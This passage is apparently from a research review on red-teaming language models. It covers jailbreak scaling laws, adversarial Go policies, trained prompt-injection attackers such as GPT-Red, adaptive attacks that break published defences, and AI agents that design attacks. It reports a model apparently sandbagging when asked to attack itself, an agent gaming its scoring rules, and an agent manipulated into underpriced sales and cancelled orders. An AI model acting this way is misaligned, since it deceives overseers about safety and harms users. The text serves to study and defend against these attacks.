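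Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes the power law. In Biroli's model, each request has its own barrier, *E*, and a single attempt succeeds with an average probability of *e*^(−*E*). The barriers follow a bell curve across requests. The share of requests that survive *N* attempts is then approximately

average over requests of exp(−*N* × *e*^(−*E*)).

This is the formula for repeated attempts again, except that *p* now differs between requests.

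The spread of the barriers matters as much as their average. Biroli fitted the model to five open language models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. For the smaller of two Qwen2.5 assistants, *E* averaged 3.07 with a standard deviation of 0.55. A request two standard deviations harder than average has a barrier of 4.17 and a 1.5% chance per attempt, so at least one of a hundred attempts succeeds about 79% of the time. For the larger assistant, the average was 4.40 and the standard deviation 1.76, so a request two standard deviations harder than average has only a 0.036% chance per attempt. A test that stopped at a hundred attempts would make such requests look safe, because it would succeed less than 4% of the time, while ten thousand attempts would succeed at least once 97% of the time.

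Biroli fitted the curve on at most 100 attempts and found that it held up to 10,000. The exponent of the supposed power law drifted upwards as attempts increased, so the number of requests the target still resisted fell faster than a fixed power law predicts. A developer who extrapolated with the fixed law would underestimate an attacker who makes many attempts. But the bell curve gives every request some chance of success, however small, so the model cannot represent requests that the attack can never get through, and it predicts that every target eventually fails completely.

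Rare failures also matter without an attacker, because a popular model answers a huge number of ordinary requests. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated the probability that each test query would produce a given bad behaviour, such as help with dangerous chemistry, even when that probability was too small for the behaviour to show up in the test. The largest probabilities grew predictably with the number of queries sampled, so they could forecast the largest probabilities in sets up to a thousand times larger than the one they had tested.

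Such forecasts suit growth in ordinary use, or an attacker who repeats one method many times, but not an attacker who changes the method.

### Whether attempts can replace capability

The experiments that varied capability allowed few attempts, and those that varied the number of attempts used random changes instead of a capable attacker. One way to connect them is to calculate how many attempts the weak attacker, which succeeds on 5% of requests within 25 attempts, would need to match an attacker as capable as the target (31%) or a much more capable one (80%). That number depends on why it failed on the other 95% of requests.

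| Assumption about the requests | Attempts to reach 31% | Attempts to reach 80% |
|---|---|---|
| All equally hard | about 180 | about 780 |
| As uneven as Biroli found for the larger Qwen2.5 assistant | about 370 | about 6,000 |
| 5% within the attacker's reach, the rest impossible for it | never | never |

These are illustrations, since Biroli measured that unevenness for random changes and a model that writes its own attacks may show a different pattern. A short test can't settle whether a larger budget makes up for lower capability, because all three assumptions produce the same 5% after 25 attempts. Under the first assumption, relatively few extra attempts make up for lower capability. Under the second it takes many more, and under the third extra attempts don't help.

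Testers can tell whether an attacker is limited by its number of attempts or by something else, such as capability, by watching how its success rate grows over a campaign. If it keeps succeeding on new requests as the campaign gets longer, it needs more attempts. If the rate flattens while a better attacker still gets through, the limit lies elsewhere. A plateau alone is weaker evidence, because the rate can look flat for thousands of attempts when the requests vary widely in difficulty.

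Extra refinement seems to bring quickly diminishing returns against recent commercial models. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) recorded the step at which attacks first succeeded as an attacker model revised its attempts. Under one procedure, 247 of 477 successes against Fable 5 came at the first step, as did 364 of 670 against Fable 5.1. By the third step, there were few new successes. The most effective attack on Fable 5.1 was also the cheapest in the study and involved no revision.

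This fits a target with some easy failures and many hard ones. It gives a developer a reason to use part of the budget on different kinds of attack before adding more steps of the same kind. A long campaign may still be useful, because the study followed only a few steps of refinement, while Hughes and colleagues made thousands of fresh attempts, and even a low rate of new successes adds up over that many.

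### When the defender spends more too

An attack's success depends on the developer's computing power as well as the attacker's, because developers can spend theirs on training models to resist. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) varied both in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*. Most of their targets were classifiers, which let them compare models across three orders of magnitude in size. The tasks included recognising spam and telling positive film reviews from negative ones. The attackers were automatic search procedures, so the researchers could give them more computing power without changing their general ability.

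Among models without safety training, larger ones were not reliably harder to attack. On a film-review task, one attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model in the Pythia family and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On a spam task, however, a model with more than fifty times as many parameters as another was easier to attack. Increasing the attack budget, by contrast, raised the success rate smoothly across models of different sizes.

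Howe and colleagues then trained the targets on successful attacks and compared the compute used for this training with the compute used to attack. When the defender doubled its compute, the attacker could keep its success rate with less than double its own, so the attacker gained if both sides doubled. This held for every model size they studied, but the attacker's advantage shrank as models grew. The researchers suggest that defenders of sufficiently large models might come out ahead if the trend continues.

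Small classifiers differ greatly from the models that developers release now, so these results may not carry over. It is better established that more computing power improves an attack even when the attacker learns nothing new, so a tester with a modest attacker can still strengthen the attack by running a longer search.

How much more computation it takes to attack a larger model depends on the attack. Ehghaghi and colleagues measured the computation needed to succeed on half of the HarmBench requests against Qwen2.5 assistants of different sizes. A gradient attack needed 20 times as much computation against the 7-billion-parameter model as against the 0.5-billion-parameter one, while an attack that picked from a short list of templates needed only 2.8 times as much.

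Much of the 20-fold increase reflects the compute needed to run a larger model, not greater safety. The larger target has 14 times as many parameters, and the compute for each step of the gradient attack grows nearly in proportion to the target's size. Measured in steps, resistance rose by less than 50%. For the attacker model that rewrote its requests, success within ten queries fell only from 99% to 97%. That attacker was itself a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, so it never faced a more capable target, and the result doesn't contradict the drop in success that Panfilov and colleagues found for attackers that did.

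### The same gap in oversight

A related problem arises when a weaker model has to supervise a stronger one. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) treated oversight as a game between two players of different ability and measured how often the overseer won. It rated models on the Elo scale used in chess, where a 400-point lead means winning about ten games for every one lost.

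They also studied chains of oversight, in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then helps to check the next. When the strongest model was 400 points above the trusted one, they estimated that oversight would succeed 51.7% of the time in debates argued before a judge, 13.5% in the deception game Mafia, 10.0% in finding flaws deliberately hidden in code, and 9.4% in a war game. Their estimates were lower for wider gaps.

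Oversight differs from red-teaming because an overseer usually gets one chance to reach a verdict, while an attacker can try again. But finding a hidden flaw in code is close to what an attacker does, and the weaker side did badly at it. Success rates ranged from 9.4% to 51.7% across tasks at the same capability gap, so a developer can't estimate the odds from a general rating without knowing the task.

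## Attackers trained to attack, and weak ones that beat strong targets

A general rating is an even poorer guide when the attacker has been trained for one particular job. The most extreme example comes from Go, a board game in which two players capture groups of each other's stones by surrounding them. KataGo, a Go program that anyone can download, plays far better than any person. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs that beat KataGo almost every time but lose to human amateurs.

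### A weak Go player that beats KataGo

Go programs usually learn by playing against themselves. Wang and colleagues instead trained their program, which they call an adversary, against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary began with random parameters and would have lost nearly every game against the full-strength version, so they started it on early, weaker versions and moved it to stronger ones as it won more. It could run KataGo's neural network on any position but couldn't read the network's parameters. During games, it used the network to predict KataGo's reply to each move.

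One adversary beat KataGo in 99.9% of games after training with only 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. But it exploited a quirk in how a game ends, and it worked only when KataGo did little or no search (looking ahead before a move). After the researchers blocked the trick with a hand-written rule, the adversary lost all 1,000 of its games.

They trained another adversary against the patched program. This one gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures it. KataGo typically rates its own chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the ring. The adversary also beats KataGo without the patch, and more search only partly protects KataGo:

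| KataGo's search steps per move | Games played | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

With 4,096 steps, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. Ten million steps take more than an hour per move on a good home computer. The adversary used only 600 steps, and giving it more did not help. But training it took a lot of computing power, about 14% of what was used to train KataGo, or roughly six years on one graphics processor of the type the researchers used as their unit.

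The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and most amateurs beat the adversary, so no single rating can put these players in order. A rating-based forecast such as Panfilov and colleagues' capability-gap curve would therefore put the adversary's chance of beating KataGo close to zero. The adversary wins because it practised against KataGo alone until it found a mistake that KataGo reliably makes.

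Calling the adversary weak is slightly misleading because it plans its moves with KataGo's own network. Wang and colleagues also ran it, without further training, against two other superhuman programs. It still predicted KataGo's replies instead of its new opponents', and won only 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. Much of its strength therefore came from access to the target.

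People did not need that access once they knew the weakness. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online, without help from a computer. Finding the weakness, however, had taken years of processor time. A developer who tests only with attackers as limited as the expected users could miss a flaw that those users will exploit as soon as somebody publishes it.

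Professionals and enthusiasts had been playing against KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before.

### Whether the defences held

KataGo's developer responded by adding positions from the ring attack to the program's training. The original adversary soon stopped winning. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence and two others by training new adversaries against each defended program.

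Further training raised the old adversary's win rate against the developer's defence from 0% back to 92%, using 8% as much computing power as the defence. The adversary won with a slight variation on the same strategy. Another adversary found a completely different weakness and won 91% of games against the December 2023 version of KataGo at a moderate search setting, though it did worse when KataGo searched more.

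Tseng and colleagues then trained KataGo until it could beat the latest adversary, trained the adversary until it could beat the new KataGo, and repeated this for nine rounds. With enough search, each new KataGo quickly learned to win more than 95% of games against the adversary it was training on, and the final version beat all eight earlier adversaries. But the ninth adversary still won 42% of games against the final KataGo, even when KataGo used 65,536 search steps per move. A separate adversary, which had never played the intermediate versions, won 81% of games when KataGo used 512 steps, after training with less than 5% as much computing power as KataGo.

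More encouragingly, the same adversary won only 4% of games at 4,096 steps, and more training didn't help it. The arms race had made the program harder to attack, though still not safe.

The remaining defence replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, which processes the board differently, in case the weakness came from the old design. The new program played at a professional level but lost 78% of its games to an adversary retrained against it.

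Most of the successful attacks were versions of the ring strategy. People see little difference between the versions and can defend against all of them in much the same way, but the program seems to have learned each one separately. The defended Go programs are therefore close to a real case of the narrow lesson in the earlier invented test. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took few resources, so stopping a known attack is an easy test for a defence. They had to train new attackers to find out how much the defences had achieved.

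### What a board game cannot show

Go gives an attacker some unusual advantages. The rules decide who won, so the result doesn't depend on a judge who could be wrong. KataGo's developer publishes every past version, which gave Wang and colleagues a series of easier opponents to train on. They could also play a fixed copy of KataGo for as long as they could pay for the computing. A company testing its own chatbot has most of these advantages, apart from the perfect judge, but an outsider has few. If the target were a large language model, spending 14% of its training budget on one attacker would also be very expensive.

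Go should favour the defender in other ways, because it has few legal moves and the program is trained to face an opponent. Tseng and colleagues chose the game partly for this reason and expect open-ended applications to be harder to defend. But they suspect that the flaw comes from learning by self-play against a single opponent of equal strength, while language models learn mostly from text written by many different people. Wang and colleagues accept that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable.

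The Go results show that an extremely capable system can lose to an attacker with little general ability, but they don't measure how often this happens with language models. The evidence for that comes from language models that researchers have trained as attackers.

### Small language models trained as attackers

*Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained to attack other models. The researchers wanted an attacker that could read a description of any goal and write a suitable attack, even for goals it had never practised. Training raised its success rate from 34% to 85% on goals it had practised, and from 21% to 29% on unfamiliar ones.

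Most of what the attacker learned therefore seems to have been specific to the goals it practised. For some unfamiliar goals, success peaked early and then fell as training continued, which also suggests overfitting.

The size of the difference is less certain because the researchers judged the two sets of goals by different methods. A language model graded the replies for familiar goals, using the same kind of written criteria that had supplied the reward in training. For unfamiliar goals, programs checked the replies for particular patterns, which can miss successes that take another form. Both attackers scored zero on some unfamiliar goals because an earlier step had changed the goal so much that the program was checking for something else. Another version of the trained attacker reached 38% on the unfamiliar set. All the targets were small open models, so the study provides little evidence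 about attacks on the most capable models.

Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Climbing the Hill*, did test an even smaller attacker on recent commercial models. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to write prompt injections and measured it on 560 test cases in which an AI agent shops, works on code or handles everyday tasks. When they trained it directly against GPT-5.6-Luna or GPT-5.6-Terra, two of OpenAI's 2026 models, it never succeeded. Every attempt in training failed, so there was no success to reward and nothing to learn from. When they trained it in stages instead, it did far better:

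| Target | Did the attacker train on it? | Success per attempt | Success within ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Luna | Yes | 69.6% | 93.8% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | Yes | 18.3% | 45.0% |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | No | 71.4% | 95.4% |
| Qwen3.6-27B-SecOPD | No | 49.0% | 87.1% |
| GPT-6-Luna | No | 21.4% | 47.3% |
| Muse-Spark-1.2 | No | 14.2% | 35.5% |
| GLM-5.3-flash | No | 7.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini-3.6-flash | No | 6.6% | 21.8% |

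The untrained 4-billion-parameter model scored zero against five of the unfamiliar targets and 0.2% within ten attempts against Muse-Spark-1.2. A developer who used it as the attacker would have concluded that these targets were almost perfectly safe. A developer who trained it directly against Luna or Terra would have concluded the same, but that attacker's zero came from the training method and didn't indicate how many working attacks existed. This second mistake is easier to make because the developer could truthfully report that the attacker had specialised training.

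These results are strong evidence that an attacker does not need to match its target in general ability. The 4-billion-parameter attacker is far less capable than the models it defeated, and its size stayed the same throughout, so all of its improvement came from training. It also got past SecOPD, a defence designed to resist adaptive prompt injection, in 87% of cases without having trained on it.

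How well the attacks transferred depended on the task as well as the target. The attacker had practised only on the coding tasks. Against GPT-6-Luna, it succeeded within ten attempts on 80% of the coding tasks, 47% of the everyday tasks and 15% of the shopping tasks. Padmakumar and colleagues found the same kind of narrowness, which was measured here with one method throughout.

A low transfer rate can also understate what the attacker could achieve with more training. When Yin and colleagues continued training the attacker against Muse-Spark-1.2, its success rate within ten attempts rose from 35.5% to 82.3%. Its success rate also rose, from 22.0% to 73.9%, against the newer Muse-Spark-1.3, which it had not trained on and which Meta had described as more resistant to prompt injection.

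In *Learning to Inject*, Chen, Zhang and Tramèr (2026) trained attacks on a small model, GPT-5-nano, and tried them on five others. The targets still finished the user's own task about as often as usual when the attacker's goal stayed the same, but less often when the researchers reused an attack for different tasks and goals. A real victim might notice the unfinished task, so a success rate alone can overstate how useful a transferred attack would be.

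### GPT-Red

Wallace and colleagues made OpenAI's GPT-Red by giving specialised training to GPT-5.5, the company's best model at the time. They used about as much computing power as OpenAI had used for the reinforcement learning of its recent GPT-5 products, and they describe this as the largest documented safety training run.

In each training round, GPT-Red receives a target AI agent's task, a harmful goal, and one place where it may insert text, such as an email or web page the agent will read. It can test drafts on the target a limited number of times before submitting a final version. After each test, it sometimes sees everything the target did, and often the probabilities the target gave to its own words. Automatic checks reject any attack that changes something a real outsider couldn't reach. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack works, and the target earns one if it resists the attack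 and finishes its original task. Both learn from the result, so each faces a stronger opponent as training goes on.

In a separate experiment, an untrained attacker that could revise its attack after each reply succeeded more often than one that made the same number of independent attempts, and its lead grew with the number of attempts.

The choice of opponents also mattered. When Wallace and colleagues trained only the attacker and left its opponent unchanged, it became good mainly against that opponent and tended to repeat one style of attack. Self-play against a single defender often had a similar effect. Wallace and colleagues therefore used many defenders that resisted different kinds of attack. In one test with nine defenders, attacks that worked on one often failed on the others, which suggests that the attacker had learned to look for each model's particular weaknesses. Perez and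 colleagues' early attacker had similarly narrowed to questions that mostly shared a single word.

GPT-Red did much better than people on scenarios that OpenAI recreated from a 2025 public contest, with the older GPT-5.1 as the target. Wallace and colleagues report that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and the human testers in 13%. Some of this difference comes from access to the target. Without access, untrained GPT-5.5 only matched the human testers, but it did much better once it could test its drafts. GPT-Red's training added a further large improvement. Wallace and colleagues warn that the result does not show that GPT-Red is better than people at red-teaming in general, because people may think of scenarios or kinds of attack that it misses.

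Comparing GPT-Red with GPT-5.5 without attack training isolates the effect of that training much better, since the two share the same starting parameters. Wallace and colleagues gave both the same tools and ten tasks that involved getting a coding agent to leak data, and ran each attacker three times. The two made similar progress on the easier tasks, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red solved harder ones. If the evaluation had included only easy tasks, the two would have scored about the same, and a developer relying on those scores would have had no reason to pay for the training.

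GPT-Red also succeeded against a system in daily use, an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red had only a description of the system and a simulation to practise on. It then got the real agent to sell an expensive item for $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. This is a single case, but it shows that attacks developed in a simulation can work on a product in use.

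### What a low success rate means when the attacker helped to train the target

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. On the contest scenarios, GPT-Red's success rate fell with each new model and was below 4% against GPT-5.6. In separate tests where the attack comes in the chat itself, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's attempts.

The 4% is an average over attempts, so it can't be compared with the 84% of scenarios in which GPT-Red beat GPT-5.1. With ten independent attempts at each scenario, a 4% average could mean at least one success in up to about a third of the scenarios.

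More importantly, GPT-5.6 had trained against GPT-Red. In the Go arms race, each new KataGo also won almost every game against the adversary it had trained on, but new adversaries could still beat it. GPT-Red's low success rate could mean that GPT-5.6 had learned to resist prompt injection in general, or that it had mostly learned to recognise the attacks GPT-Red tends to write. GPT-Red is a somewhat better test than an old Go adversary because it can adjust its drafts to the target's replies, but its training had covered OpenAI's models only up to GPT-5.5.

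To find out whether the improvement was general, Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of GPT-Red's attacks and tested it on the stronger half. They also excluded some datasets and all coding-agent tasks from this training. On the attacks and tasks held out of training, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks. It had never seen them, so it must have learned something that carries over, but it still failed far more often than one would expect from the 4%. Some of these failures may be marking errors, which Wallace and colleagues say can keep any model from a perfect score.

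They also replayed the human testers' attacks from the contest, and GPT-5.6 resisted all of them, though one was wrongly marked as a success. Because the list of attacks was fixed, this is good evidence that GPT-5.6 resists those attacks but much weaker evidence that it would resist people who could adapt to it.

Yin and colleagues' test is a more independent check because their small attacker had no connection with GPT-Red. Their test cases differed from OpenAI's, but after training against Luna and Terra, the attacker succeeded within ten attempts on nearly all cases against Luna and almost half of those against Terra. OpenAI's 0.05% figure is for Sol, so buyers can't assume it applies to other GPT-5.6 models.

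The most informative test would be a new attacker trained directly against Sol with resources like GPT-Red's, but outsiders can't easily run it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI built GPT-Red to hack its own AI, and hid it*, reports that OpenAI will not release GPT-Red, and that its stated reason is to keep the model's abilities away from malicious users. That is a sensible precaution, but it means only OpenAI can repeat its measurements.

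Wallace and colleagues describe robustness as "far from solved". GPT-Red had less training on images, long conversations and jailbreaks, so its results are weaker evidence about those. But the researchers also note that the contest tests left out the extra protections that surround the model in a product, so the tests probably overstate how often a real attacker would succeed. OpenAI says it will keep using human and outside testers alongside GPT-Red.

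### The target as its own critic

If no other model is as capable as the target, the developer may have to use a copy of the target as the attacker. Kang, Rawls and colleagues (2026) studied how to do this in *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer*. They split the attacker's work into explaining why the last attempt failed and writing the next one. They compared three ways of assigning these two jobs, always using the same underlying model for the target and both jobs, so the capability gap was zero in every case.

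| Who explains the failure | Who writes the next attack | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| A separate copy | A separate copy | 57.3% |
| The target | A separate copy | 63.2% |
| The target | The target | 46.2% |

Here "the target" means the same session that just resisted the attack, which still remembers everything it read and did. A separate copy has only the record that the testers pass on. The target's explanations were more useful, especially for prompt injections, where a failure can depend on what the agent found in its files and tools. When Kang and colleagues removed the target's reasoning from its memory, later attacks succeeded 6 to 17 percentage points less often. Such access strengthens a developer's test but doesn't make it more realistic, because outside attackers rarely have it.

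The target was bad at writing the next attack partly because it refused. It declined in 47.8% of tasks when it had to do this itself, compared with 13.9% when a separate copy did so. But refusal can't explain the whole drop. GPT-5.1 refused in only 3.6% of tasks under one software framework, yet its success rate on direct requests for harmful actions fell from 85.5% to 60.6%. Kang and colleagues think the model may have been deliberately writing weak attacks, known as sandbagging, but they note that behaviour alone cannot establish a motive.

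If a developer tests a model with itself and the model holds back as an attacker, the target looks safer than it is. Kang and colleagues note that the measured robustness then partly reflects the attacker's behaviour. Counting refusals separately would catch some of these cases, but it would miss weak attacks that look like genuine attempts.

The pattern was less clear in a smaller check on a newer model, GPT-5.5. The best arrangement was again for the target to explain and a separate copy to write. But in three of the four settings, letting the target do both jobs worked slightly better than using separate copies for both, the reverse of their order in the main results. The loss from having the target write the attacks also shrank, from 17 percentage points in the main study to between 2.4 and 10.6. How much a model holds back when it attacks itself seems to depend on the model and the software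 around it, so a developer would have to measure it again for each new release.

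## Defences that passed weak tests and failed stronger ones

An attacker that tries its best with the wrong method can be as misleading as one that holds back. Researchers can show this by taking a defence that passed its developers' own test and attacking it again with a stronger method. The defence hasn't changed, so any change in the result comes from the attack.

### Image classifiers

Uesato and colleagues re-tested five published defences for image classifiers. They measured the share of attacked pictures that each defended classifier still labelled correctly, first under the kind of attack the defence's developers had used and then under a stronger one.

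| Defence | Accuracy under the original kind of attack | Accuracy under the stronger attack |
|---|---|---|
| PixelDefend, which cleans each picture with a generative model | 75% | below 10% |
| High-level guided denoiser, which cleans each picture with a trained network | 75% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 36% | below 1% |
| JPEG compression | 15% | 0% |
| Adversarial training | 47% | just under 47% |

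The denoiser had won a competition against more than 100 attackers, none of which had access to its internals. Its developers had also tested it with an attacker that had access to the classifier's internals, but that attacker designed its pictures to fool the classifier without the denoiser. When Uesato and colleagues attacked the classifier and denoiser together, accuracy fell to zero.

Adversarial training was the only one of the five defences that they had not expected to be obscured. For only 0.2% of pictures, their gradient-free attack succeeded where the gradient attack had failed. They call this evidence "far from conclusive". The trained classifier still mislabels more than half of the attacked pictures, so adversarial training is not a strong defence, but the classifier's published accuracy seems to have been about right.

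*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from one leading conference that were claimed, without proof, to withstand an attacker with full access. Seven of them worked by making the gradient useless to the attacker. The paper's attacks broke six of these completely and one partly, while staying within the limits on the attacker specified for each defence. The other two used adversarial training, and the attacks did not refute the claims made for them.

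A few checks can reveal a faulty attack. An attack that takes many small steps should beat one that takes a single step, and an attacker that sees the target's internals should do better than one that doesn't. Random guessing shouldn't find failures that a gradient attack misses. An attacker that may change the picture as much as it likes should always succeed. If a developer's results fail any of these checks, the attack probably needs fixing, and its low success rate is not yet evidence that the defence works.

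Developers responded to this work by testing more carefully, and the share of new defences with an adaptive test rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, then picked thirteen recent defences to cover a range of ideas, and got past all of them. The successful attacks were simpler than the developers' own and used only known tools. Many of the developers' adaptive tests were weak because they reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without changing it to suit the new one.

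Adversarial training has lasted better than the other defences. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that it still holds up in tests, though it scales poorly to large models and protects only against the kinds of input change used in training. Some defences come with mathematical proofs, but these typically cover only changes even smaller than the ones people fail to notice.

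### Twelve defences for language models

When attention moved to language models, many developers went back to testing with fixed lists of attacks. Nasr and colleagues re-tested twelve defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Their automated attacks all repeatedly write candidate inputs, score the results and use the best ones to write more. The researchers ran this loop using reinforcement learning, gradients, or a search in which a language model rewrites earlier attempts.

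| Kind of defence | Success rate of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|
| Extra wording in the prompt | Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching above 95%, RPO 96–98% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers 100%, StruQ 100%, MetaSecAlign 96% |
| A separate model that filters inputs or outputs | PromptGuard 94%, Protect AI 90%, Model Armor 90%, PIGuard 71% |
| A hidden check that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about | Data Sentinel bypassed in every case, MELON 95% |

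Spotlighting marks the text the model should trust, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material. Nasr and colleagues cite a success rate of 1% for fixed attacks on these defences, but that figure is for Spotlighting on a model already trained against prompt injection. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the fixed attack succeeded 28% of the time with Spotlighting and 30% with no defence, so Spotlighting did very little there even against this weak test.

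The results for GPT-5 Mini are a better example of false assurance. The fixed attack never succeeded against the model with no added defence, while the search attack succeeded 75% of the time. A developer could have added any defence, measured a 0% success rate with the fixed attack, and credited the defence for it.

These figures are not a ranking of the defences, because Nasr and colleagues chose whichever attack they thought most likely to beat each one and followed different benchmarks for different defences. PIGuard has the best figure, 71%, but some of its apparent strength may come from blocking legitimate work. A Gemini 2.5 Pro agent completed 39% of its ordinary tasks with PIGuard, compared with 74% without it.

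The results also do not show that every possible defence fails. Nasr and colleagues left out designs in which an agent settles on its plan before reading outside material, because their attacks would have failed in most of the chosen scenarios. Such designs suit only a limited range of tasks. The search attack also succeeded less often against GPT-5 Mini than against most other models, with rates between 47% and 81% depending on the defence. The researchers expect a bigger budget to raise those rates, but they did not test this.

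### Adaptation, attempts and people

The adaptive attacks differed from the fixed ones in several ways at once. Nasr and colleagues compare a fixed attack template with the best result from up to 800 queries, so some of the increase in success comes from having more attempts. Their tests of MELON on Llama 3.3 help separate the causes. The fixed attack succeeded 23% of the time. The search attack succeeded 76% of the time with no information about MELON, and 95% with the paper and code. Feedback and extra attempts together therefore added 53 points, and knowledge of the defence added another 19.

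Tests by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) better isolate the effect of adapting attacks to the target. In January 2025, CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* described prompt-injection tests on agents running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which then had one of the best records on the public benchmark AgentDojo. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Testers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this model on some of the benchmark's tasks and tested them on others. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time, and the new attacks also worked in three simulated workplaces not used to develop them.

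In a separate comparison, CAISI attempted each of five harmful tasks 25 times instead of once, which raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. A better attack therefore made more difference for this model than repeating an existing one, although the two comparisons used different tasks.

*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) let AI attackers read the target's earlier replies and change their approach. Their success rate rose from 0–1% in the first round to 7.9–16.8% over fifteen rounds. But fifteen independent attempts with a 1% chance each would succeed at least once 14% of the time, so these figures alone don't establish that the attackers learned anything.

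Human attackers added something that the automated search lacked. Nasr and colleagues ran a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Most submissions failed, and with MELON in place, no more than 2.4% succeeded against any model. Participants still beat every challenge, so a defence can stop nearly all attempts and yet fail in every scenario.

People and the search attack both tried 29 of the scenarios. As a group, people succeeded in all of them, and the search succeeded in 69%. Three participants attempted all 29. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. The search ran only once per scenario, whereas many people usually worked on each one separately. I think this comparison is better evidence for using many different attackers than for people being better than machines. OpenAI's GPT-Red has since beaten human testers on one set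 of scenarios.

Different AI attackers also complement each other. Jain and colleagues pooled three attacker models and found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful inputs as the best single attacker found. However, the pool had three times the budget, so they can't attribute the whole gain to the variety of attackers.

### Later re-tests

*Revisiting JBShield* and other 2026 papers treat adaptive testing as a condition for taking a safety claim seriously. *Revisiting JBShield* cites an earlier re-test of Circuit Breakers in which the attack success rate reached 100% after only three changes to the attack used in the original evaluation.

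*AutoDojo* (2026) generates new prompt injections for each defence. On an agent running GPT-4o-mini, five defences had kept the success rate of fixed attacks close to zero. The generated attacks got through all of them except Progent, which uses explicit rules to limit what an agent may do with its tools.

In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an AI attacker that learned from each reply made more than 20,000 attacks on nine defence set-ups. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only one that held was ordinary code that checked each reply before the user saw it, and it let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. The shop could similarly protect its refund PIN with a few lines of code that check every outgoing message for the four digits. This works when code can recognise the failure, but no comparable check exists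 for "dangerous advice".

An automated adaptive attack can also be weak. *APEX* (2026), which presents a defence of the same name, tested AutoDojo's attacks on an agent running DeepSeek-V4-Flash and found that they did little better than the original fixed attacks. The paper leaves this setting out of its adaptive results because the attacks put too little extra pressure on the defence. Including it would have shown readers a low success rate under an "adaptive attack", which could easily have led them to overestimate the defence.

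### AI agents that devise the attacks

Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated" because each defence needs its own careful analysis. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this claim in *AutoAdvExBench* by giving AI agents the papers and code for 75 implementations of image-classifier defences and asking them to write attacks. Of the 75 implementations, 51 came from real research projects and 24 from a course that had rewritten known defences to be easy to study.

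The conference version of *AutoAdvExBench* reports that the strongest combination of agents broke 87% of the teaching versions of defences but only 37% of the real defences. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 broke similar shares of the teaching versions (75% and 79%), but 13% and 30% of the real defences. Results on teaching versions can therefore hide a large difference between attackers.

AI agents were doing better by 2026. In *Claudini* (2026), Panfilov, Romov and colleagues gave agents such as Claude Opus 4.6 more than 30 published attack methods and asked them to invent better ones. Over about a hundred rounds, the agents wrote, tested and revised algorithms that search for attacks, rather than writing the attacks themselves.

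One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an OpenAI model that filters harmful messages. The best existing method got 48% of 40 unseen harmful requests past it, and the best new one got 80%. Both methods had the same computing budget, so the improvement came from a better algorithm. Such figures depend heavily on the details of the test, and an earlier abstract of *Claudini* gives at most 10% for existing methods and 40% for the new ones.

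The other main target was MetaSecAlign, one of the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues broke. After careful tuning, the best earlier automated method made it print a chosen word in 82% of cases. Methods that two of the agents had developed on unrelated models, for a different task, succeeded in all 50 cases. Printing a word is harmless, so this test measures control over the model more than damage.

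*Claudini* weakens the 2020 claim without quite refuting it. The agents mostly combined and tuned existing ideas, and they did much worse when they started without the library of earlier methods. People also chose the goal and the scoring. In one run, the agent ran out of real improvements and began to exploit the scoring rules, and its apparent gains did not carry over to unseen requests. The researchers still argue that any new defence should at least survive such agents. That seems reasonable for defences on open models, but the methods need access to the target's internals, so outsiders cannot run them directly on a model they can reach only through a company's website.

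### Do unlimited attackers exaggerate the risk?

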